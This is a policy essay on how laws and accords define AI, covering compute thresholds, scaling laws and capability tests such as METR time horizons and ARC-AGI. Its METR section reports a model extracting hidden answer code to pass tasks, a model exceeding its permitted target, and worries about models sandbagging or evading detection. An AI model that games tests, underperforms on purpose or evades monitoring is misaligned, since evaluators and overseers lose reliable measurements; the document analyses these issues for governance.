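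Canada's directive on automated decisions mentions people in a better way. Its definition of AI does compare the technology with humans, describing it as technology for tasks that would ordinarily need "biological brainpower". But the directive applies to any "automated decision system", meaning any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. A rule for banks with this scope would cover the formula, the credit-scoring model and the language model. The people it mentions are the officials whose judgment the software assists or replaces, and nobody has to show that the software judges as they did, or as well as they did.

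New Zealand's 2020 charter on government algorithms has no technical definition. Agencies that sign it agree to focus on algorithms with a high risk of unintended consequences, or a significant impact if things go wrong. Because this test is based on effects, it would exclude a harmless device such as a sundial. However, an agency has to estimate an algorithm's effects before it knows whether the charter's commitments apply.

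### Lists of techniques and human goals

A list of techniques is clearer than any of these, and 17 of the documents in Weitzel's survey name particular methods. But methods change. If a law against abusive images had named generative adversarial networks, a common way to generate pictures in 2018, it would not have covered diffusion models, which start from a degraded image and predict what is missing. Most developers had switched to diffusion models by 2024.

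The EU's abandoned list would have gone out of date more slowly, because its groups were so broad and the Commission could have amended it. But it included statistical methods in general, and so covered much ordinary data analysis. Canada's Bill C-27 had the same difficulty. The 2022 version named genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning, then added "or another technique", which made the list almost useless as a limit. A proposed amendment would have replaced the list with a definition based on using a model to make inferences. Legislators who give up a list therefore tend to rely on the word "infer", which leaves them with the problem illustrated by Weitzel's sundial.

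Weitzel also objects to the phrase "human-defined objectives". He argues that if a system stopped pursuing the goals people had given it, it would no longer count as AI, so the law would stop applying to the systems we most want to control. The OECD later changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives", which the EU adopted. Weitzel thinks this fails too, because an implicit objective is one that the explicit objective implies.

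Other readings are possible. The 2019 wording defines AI as a system that *can* make predictions for human-defined objectives, and a system that has gone wrong may still be able to do so. The EU's recitals add that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, so an implicit objective could be one that it acquired in training. A legislator can avoid the argument by not specifying whose objectives they are, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did when it adapted the OECD's definition and wrote only "a given set of objectives".

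### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Most of these drafters were trying to describe software, but the comparison with people returned in political language. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Superintelligence" usually means intelligence far beyond that of humans, as Bostrom defines it.

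The duties in the accord don't depend on that meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it is a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce in court, and it applies to companies that develop and deploy "frontier models". They are supposed to do four things:

- monitor what their models can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems;
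- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outsider check them as well;
- put a committee of the board in charge of overseeing all this.

A company can do all of these without deciding whether its model is more intelligent than a person. "Frontier" is a comparison with other AI models, not with people. The accord also avoids most of the usual problems of scope because it is voluntary and covers only those who signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the event but didn't sign, so Microsoft made no commitment, however advanced its models may be.

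The new term could matter more elsewhere. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, or by 28 November. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes Trump's explanation that "the word super is the best word of all".

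If officials keep the 2020 definition of AI and change only the name, the law will cover the same systems as before, and a bank's credit-scoring model will be called a super intelligence whatever its abilities. If they instead define a super intelligence as a system that outperforms people, they will change the law's scope. Any rule that uses the term will need a test comparing human and machine performance, and may not apply to the credit-scoring model.

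Leaving the term undefined would also be risky. The literature review *AI is Like…* points out that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the meaning experts use. If a law left "super intelligence" undefined, a judge might well take it to mean something cleverer than a human.

### How an analogy can steer a rule

*AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a slave and the new electricity, and describes what each one encourages policymakers to notice. Calling AI a product, for example, suggests product-safety law, which may not address dangers during development or harms to people's rights. Such effects are easy to exaggerate. In a 2011 experiment that the review describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than those who read about it as a "virus",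 but most of the second group favoured it too.

Analogies may have more influence in court, where judges often have to fit a new technology into an old category. *AI is Like…* explains that Section 230, a US law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer may get some of this protection if a court treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for false statements in the chatbot's output if the court treats it as a creator of content.

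A procedural description of a chatbot can help a court decide whether to compare it to a search engine. Suppose the chatbot's output accuses a dentist of fraud. The comparison is quite good if the program copied the accusation from a patient's review and linked to it, but poor if the language model produced the accusation fragment by fragment and it appears on no website. The court can make this distinction without knowing whether the chatbot believed the accusation.

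Lawsuits over image generators also involve competing comparisons. Artists who sued the developers called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Some defenders replied that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Comparing the model to a human inspector helps the developers, because people are free to study paintings and learn from them. But whether a model contains copies depends on its parameters, and engineers can investigate this by trying to make the model reproduce pictures from its training data. Whether developers should have the same freedom as human students is a separate question, which the inspector comparison doesn't settle.

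The analogy used for autonomous weapons affects who has to obey the law. Lawyers have compared them to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, with very different results under the laws of war. If the machine counts as a weapon, the duty to avoid harming civilians falls on the people who launch it. Treating it as a soldier suggests that the machine could have such duties itself, which would require a claim about its abilities that the weapon analogy does not require.

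## Thresholds set by the amount of computation

Laws in the EU and California impose duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed number of operations. Engineers can count operations, so nobody has to compare a model with a person to tell whether it passes the threshold. This makes compute thresholds the closest thing in AI policy to a purely procedural trigger. But someone still has to justify the number, and the justification may rely on comparing models with people.

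### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. A rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, training the model above would take 3,000 of these chips about eleven weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A company that rents out the chips can use this method to check a developer's figure without seeing the training data or the model's design.

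Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count, because it typically adds only about 1 per cent to the computation and because many outside developers may fine-tune the same model. California includes it. If a company uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main run and 1 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ is above California's threshold, but the main run alone is below it. The case for ignoring fine-tuning gets weaker as developers use a larger share of their computation on it.

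### The thresholds in force

| Training compute | Where | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines of July 2025 | A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | California, since January 2026 | A model trained on broad data for general use counts as a "frontier model" |

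The 70-billion-parameter model uses 63 times the first amount, about two-thirds of the second and 6 per cent of the third. In the EU, its developer would have to meet the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. If the model used more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer would also have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

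The EU figures are presumptions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above 10²³ may in exceptional cases fall outside the category if it lacks generality, and one below may fall inside it. Developers can also contest the presumption at 10²⁵, and the European Commission (2025) notes in its guidelines that it may designate further models as posing systemic risk. The underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the test compares models with one another rather than with people.

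The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a fixed computation threshold for frontier models. Anyone who trains one must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Other American rules are less settled. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a compute threshold. Tam, in *United States*, lists a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 and annual audits in Illinois from 2028. The proposals in Congress have not yet become law.

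### What falls as computation rises

The technical case for these thresholds rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. As training compute grows, a language model's average error in predicting text falls in a fairly regular way.

Researchers measure the error by the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 1/2 and the next token was "Paris", the error is 1 bit. At 1/4 the error is 2 bits, and at 1/8 it is 3. The average over a large body of text is called the loss. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose.

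Suppose that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP has 2 bits of unavoidable error and 1 bit of avoidable error, and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the remaining avoidable error. These numbers are invented, but real scaling laws often have a similar shape.

| Training compute | Average error | Probability of the right token that gives this error |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 3.00 bits | 12.5% |
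| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.70 bits | 15% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.49 bits | 18% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.34 bits | 20% |

A scaling law doesn't compare a network with human ability. People wrote most of the text, so in that sense they supply the right answers, but the calculation doesn't involve how well a person would guess the next word or whether the network predicts it the way a person would.

A legislator who saw only this table also couldn't tell how dangerous the four models are, for example whether any of them could help someone make a poison.

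### From prediction error to danger

Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with loss, loss correlates with what a model can do, and what it can do correlates with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

A model's abilities can improve unevenly as its loss falls. On some tasks, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones. On others, an ability seems to appear suddenly, sometimes because the test is all-or-nothing, so a smooth improvement in each step produces a jump in the success rate. For example, suppose a break-in to a computer network takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 60 per cent.

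The risk from a model's abilities depends on much besides the model. A program that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and the result depends on who uses it first, how many people want to do harm, and how quickly companies repair their systems. The same model could therefore pose different risks in two countries.

Legislators therefore had no measurement of how many operations make a model dangerous, but they could see how much computation existing models had used. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds set above the largest current models, level with them, or below them. Biden's order set its general threshold above them, and by July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model that exceeded it. The EU set its threshold level with the largest models, at 10²⁵ operations, which covered one model by the developer's own account and a few others, including GPT-4, by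 outside estimates. Setting a threshold above all existing models is a sensible precaution because it covers models whose abilities nobody has yet seen, but it doesn't show that such models are dangerous.

The EU's lower figure was also a matter of judgment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, records that the indicator for general-purpose models rose from 10²² in the working paper to 10²³ in the final guidelines. A tenfold change is large for a law, but the biggest training runs were growing about fourfold every year, a rate at which they would grow tenfold in under two years.

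California's statute does describe the danger, and here people reappear. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of one of three kinds:

- The model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is a comparison of performance, since it measures the help against what an expert could give.
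- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The reference to a human identifies the act and makes no claim about how the model works.
- It evades the control of its developer or user. This is a comparison of power.

Only the first needs a human standard of ability, and the legislature could have left that standard out, because the definition already requires the help to contribute materially to a disaster. Without "expert-level", the definition would also cover a model that gave someone mediocre advice which they used to kill 50 people. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be the same under either wording.

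### A first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators need an easy way to decide which models to examine, and that the amount of computation used in training is the most practical one available, though they don't claim it measures danger well. Developers know this amount before training begins, so a government can require them to protect a model against theft while it is still in training. A company can tune a model to do badly on a test without losing the ability being tested, but deliberately using less computation usually makes the model less capable. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also exempts most universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

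Other laws use rough filters too. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. Having that many users is a reason to check whether a platform does harm, though it doesn't prove that it does.

On this view, a model that crosses the threshold should face closer examination, and the results should determine what its developer has to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute shouldn't decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is less closely tied to risk than a model's abilities are.

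Hooker is much more sceptical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). When she wrote the essay, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's summary for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, adds that thresholds could draw safety researchers away from harms that are already happening. It suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways of choosing which models to examine.

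Specialised programs illustrate her worry about small models. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. A biological design tool that used similarly little could be dangerous and still fall far below every general threshold. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that this works, because data quality matters more for such tools, there is less research on how they scale, and many laboratories can afford them.

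Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds. They want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute. A bank that uses a discriminatory program to refuse loans should face the same law whether the program took 10²⁶ operations to train or a few million. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if passing a threshold only means registering a model with the government, wrongly including a model does little harm, and the government learns who is building what. The paper accepts that rules restricting how a company may release a model would need much better evidence.

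Hooker and her critics agree that compute is a poor measure of risk. They disagree mostly about how much in a law should depend on it. The critics' reply works well for registration and reporting, but less well for models below the threshold. If a legislature passes a compute threshold and then treats the problem as solved, a dangerous small model will get no special attention. California's legislature foresaw this, accepting in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

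### How a fixed number goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed ability needs

> original compute ÷ gᵗ

With a threefold improvement each year, that is a ninth of the original after two years. With a sixfold improvement, it is a thirty-sixth. An ability that once took exactly 10²⁶ operations would then need the following:

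| Yearly improvement | Share needed after two years | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 1/9 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1/36 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

In the last row, a model with that ability would be below both California's threshold and the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

The real rate is uncertain. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At the rates in that range, an ability might need between about a third and a twenty-eighth of the original compute after two years. These estimates average past progress in predicting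 text, so the rate for a particular dangerous ability could be quite different.

A regulator could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the rule would then cover more and more small developers. At 2024 prices, a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million. If efficiency improved threefold a year, training a model with the same ability would cost under $8 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

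A fixed threshold will also cover many models where it once covered a few, because companies keep building larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The threshold can therefore burden regulators with too many models while still missing newer, more efficient ones that fall below it.

Heim and Koessler think that other factors besides efficiency should help decide which way the threshold moves. It can rise if companies get better at defending their networks, which makes a given hacking ability less dangerous, or if tests show that models of a certain size are harmless. They also point to what may be a confusion in the EU Act, which requires the Commission to take account of "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the figure. Cheaper chips let more people afford 10²⁵ operations,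 but they don't make a model trained with that many operations more dangerous.

A threshold could move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If the largest model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. This keeps the number of models covered manageable and still requires no comparison with humans. However, older models would be released from scrutiny whenever someone built a bigger one, even though their capabilities hadn't changed.

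California has kept a fixed compute threshold, but Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* notes that the state's Department of Technology must carry out an annual assessment. Some legislators would use money instead. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the full licensing scheme in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Revenue, like compute, is easy to measure without comparing machines with people, but it is better evidence that a company can afford a safety team than that it needs one.

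### Computation at run time and copied abilities

Training compute excludes the computation used to run a model after it is trained. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Suppose each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a program that opens a particular lock, and an attacker can test each program automatically. If the attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts give a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. Generating those 5,000 answers takes 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one nine-millionth of the compute used in training.

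*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation at run time could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. Adding run-time computation to the total is difficult because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model. The same model could be below the threshold when writing a birthday message and above it when working on a mathematical proof.

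The effect is limited when success is hard to recognise. The attacker in the lock example knows at once when an attempt has worked, but nobody can test 5,000 business strategies that way. According to the same paper, someone who gave a model like GPT-4 100,000 times its usual run-time computation might be unable to use most of it well, although some newer systems kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Heim and Koessler likewise thought in 2024 that improvements after training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. A regulator can leave some room for such improvements by setting the training threshold lower than it otherwise would.

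Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to get below a threshold. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is under the EU's 10²³ indicator. Yet it may have abilities that would have taken far more computation to develop from ordinary text.

The EU deals with this by counting the teacher's computation too, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. If the teacher is the 70-billion-parameter model, the student's total rises to nearly 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the indicator. This closes a loophole, but a small company that trains on text from another firm's chatbot may not know how much computation went into it. A student that learned very little from an enormous teacher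 also gets almost the same total as one that learned nearly everything from the same teacher.

### Capping computation outright

Some advocates want to use thresholds to stop training altogether. Aguirre, a physicist, proposes that governments limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ FLOP at first, and the rate at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. His total includes the training of every model that contributed, so developers can't use distillation to avoid the limit. To enforce the limits, he would require that specialised chips run only with repeated permission from an outside authority, similar to the way a stolen phone can be locked remotely. Only a few companies make these chips, so he thinks the limits would be far easier to enforce than any rule about software.

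His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that performs essentially all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, and then superintelligence far beyond that.
2. People couldn't control such systems.
3. The only known way to build powerful general AI uses enormous amounts of computation.
4. Governments should therefore cap computation.

The first step compares performance. The second compares power, although Aguirre supports it partly by arguing that we couldn't understand or predict something more capable than ourselves. The third is about engineering. Someone who rejected all talk of "human level" could still argue for the cap by replacing the first two steps with the claim that systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation might act in ways that nobody could stop.

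Aguirre has doubts about "human level" because people differ enormously in ability, and a machine can be far ahead of them at one task and behind at another. He nevertheless hopes the caps will keep AI's general ability "to approximately human level". The comparison is essential here because it defines the policy's goal. He also uses it in his proposal for legal liability, which would be strictest for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He counts a system as highly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A court applying that rule would have to compare the system's performance with that of experts, whereas an inspector enforcing the caps would only have to measure the amount of computation.

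Comparing AI to human thought doesn't help to choose the number, however. Aguirre picked 10²⁷ partly because it was more computation than any system trained by March 2025 had used, and he accepts that a higher or lower figure might turn out to be right. He would need evidence that models below 10²⁷ stay near human level if he justified the number that way, or that people could stop whatever those models did if he justified it by power. He admits that the cap alone, unless it was quite low, probably wouldn't prevent AI capable of serious social disruption. The cap would also have to fall as efficiency improved, because at a threefold improvement each year, what took 10²⁷ operations would need only 1.1 × 10²⁶ two years later.

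Aguirre's limit on speed concerns how fast a system acts, and so whether anyone could respond in time, which was Wiener's concern. But operations per second are a poor measure of how fast a system acts. By Aguirre's estimates, an ordinary language model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person does, while OpenAI's o3 model would need about 10²⁰ to match human speed on certain puzzles. A cap of 10²⁰ would therefore allow o3 to work on those puzzles at about a person's pace, and an ordinary model to process text at least 10,000 times as fast as a person.

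*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes compute thresholds as the trigger for a pause. It argues that tests of a model's abilities can't serve as the main trigger because they can't account for every risk, and that regulators should be able to revise the thresholds quickly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* rejects this use of compute thresholds, in which the number of operations decides whether a project may go ahead.

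A mistake would be more serious under a cap than under a first filter. If a harmless model is above a reporting threshold, its developer has to do some extra tests and paperwork. If it is above a cap, nobody is allowed to train it, so nobody can show that it would have been harmless. Aguirre accepts this drawback because he thinks it dangerous to build a system first and then decide whether it is safe. By then the developer will have spent a great deal of money and will want to use the system, and someone may steal it.

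## Capability tests that use people as the yardstick

Regulators who use training compute to decide which models to examine still have to find out what those models can do. Many capability tests report the answer by comparing a model with people, who can supply several different things:

- a unit, if testers measure the size of a task by how long it takes a person, much as a walker might say that a village is two hours away;
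- a pass mark, if a machine has to match what people scored;
- a theory, if testers use what psychologists know about human minds to decide what to test and what the results mean.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures models by their "time horizon". A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

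1. Testers collect tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first version had 170. In one, the model has to pick out a certain kind of file from four names, which takes a person 3 seconds. Another is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, which takes 56 minutes.
2. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks against the clock. Testers combine the successful times using the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).
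3. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
4. Testers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has this form:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50 per cent for a one-hour task and 20 per cent for a four-hour task.

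The hours in a time horizon are always the hours that people need for a task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. The method also involves no claim about how the model works inside.

Testers can use human time to put very different models on one scale. Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-2 (2019) a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) a horizon of 110 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for different kinds of task.

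Human performance also sets the pass mark for some tasks. On a set of eight-hour research problems with graded scores, a model succeeds only if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are least certain for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, it included 31 that were supposed to take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that about 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty-two.

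The times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. METR's timings are closer to a contractor's because the people it hires don't already know the project.

METR (2026), a note by one of the method's main developers, lists further limits. Horizons on visual computer tasks, such as clicking through a web page, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Testers also leave out people's failed attempts when they calculate times. Counting these as evidence that a task takes longer would raise the figures.

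Some of these errors matter little for measuring progress. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. The same error would matter more for a law that set a limit of ten hours, because it could put a model on the wrong side of the limit.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found another problem when they re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated how hard each task was for the systems and compared this with how long it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

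They also gave each system an ability score that isn't measured in human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). Their model used human times to help estimate task difficulty, but the general technique, item-response theory, can estimate it from the pattern of successes and failures alone. Testers could therefore rank models without timing anyone, but few legislators would know how to interpret an ability score of 1.7, while human time is easy to understand.

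### Scoring "cheating"

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The result depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
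| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It regards all readings above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few long tasks. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied.

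METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A reviewer can establish this from a record of the model's actions without deciding what it intended. When we say that a pupil cheated, by contrast, we usually mean that she knew the rule and broke it on purpose. Because METR's definition doesn't require this, METR could replace "cheating" with "using a disallowed method" and get the same three numbers.

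Someone still has to decide what is disallowed. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. If the instructions don't mention a hidden file, reviewers have to judge whether reading it was within the expected limits.

The right way to score such an attempt also depends on what the test is for. A company that wants working software would count it as a failure. A government worried about hacking might care more about the attempt than the task, because the model found a way round the restrictions on a computer system. But counting it as a success would also be misleading, since a short cut that solves a twenty-hour programming task may take only a few minutes to find. It would be better to report these attempts separately.

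OpenAI later built a test for a related behaviour. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This measure requires a rule about which targets are allowed, but no human score.

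The result comes from the company that sells both models, and good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. To test that possibility, evaluators would also have to check whether the model behaves differently when monitors can't catch it.

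### Puzzles that people can solve

METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models. The ARC-AGI puzzles are instead meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). This aim follows from Chollet's view that researchers should measure general AI over the range of tasks humans do.

In the latest version, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*, a player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered using a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

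The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people out of ten solved each one. Many games had six or more solvers, but a typical person might not solve them all.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a fairly good human player. Testers divide the human's number of actions by the model's and square the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model scores 25 per cent for that level. If the model needed 100, it scores 1 per cent. Calculations between moves don't count as actions, so a model can use a huge amount of computation without lowering its score.

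The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. This showed that models could almost never solve certain games that some people could solve at first sight. It was poor evidence about the overall gap between people and machines, because the designers had chosen games that people could solve. A designer could also choose tasks that people would fail, such as multiplying twenty-digit numbers in a second.

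By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, each using a different harness, the program that connects a model to the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that it scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness even with its reasoning setting off. OpenAI had already shown that such choices matter in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

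The human pass mark was the same throughout, so the mark alone didn't determine whether the model passed. A regulator would also have to specify the harness, and would probably want the most effective one a user could obtain.

It is also risky to assume that a task is hard for a machine because it is hard for people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports findings that human and machine difficulty don't correlate on similar visual puzzles, and takes this as a sign that AI reasons in a fundamentally different way. A tester can check whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty on the tasks in question without comparing how people and AI reason. Human difficulty is a fairly good predictor on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and machine success on video-understanding tasks, so hours would be a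 poor unit of difficulty for those.

### Human abilities as a checklist

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide which abilities count. Psychologists developed this theory from patterns in people's test scores. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, so the theory groups these results under one ability.

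Hendrycks and colleagues chose a theory of human cognition because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They adapted tests of human abilities for machines and found that the AI systems of the time could solve roughly half of these often simple tests.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions whether the adapted tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Suppose an examiner reads out eight digits and asks for them in reverse order. This tests a person's short-term memory, because she can't look at the digits again. A language model has all of them in its input, so a correct answer may show something other than short-term memory. Evidence that the theory fits people can't settle this, and researchers would have to find out whether machines' abilities group together in the same way as people's.

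This definition therefore relies on more than a comparison of performance, because the meaning of each score depends on a theory about people. It is useful for measuring how closely a machine's abilities match ours, but much less useful for finding dangerous systems. A program that failed every test of hearing would score lower but might still be able to break into a hospital's computers.

### Counting steps in a simulated attack

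The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests that ability more directly. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. On the way, the model has to explore the network, steal passwords and move from one computer to another.

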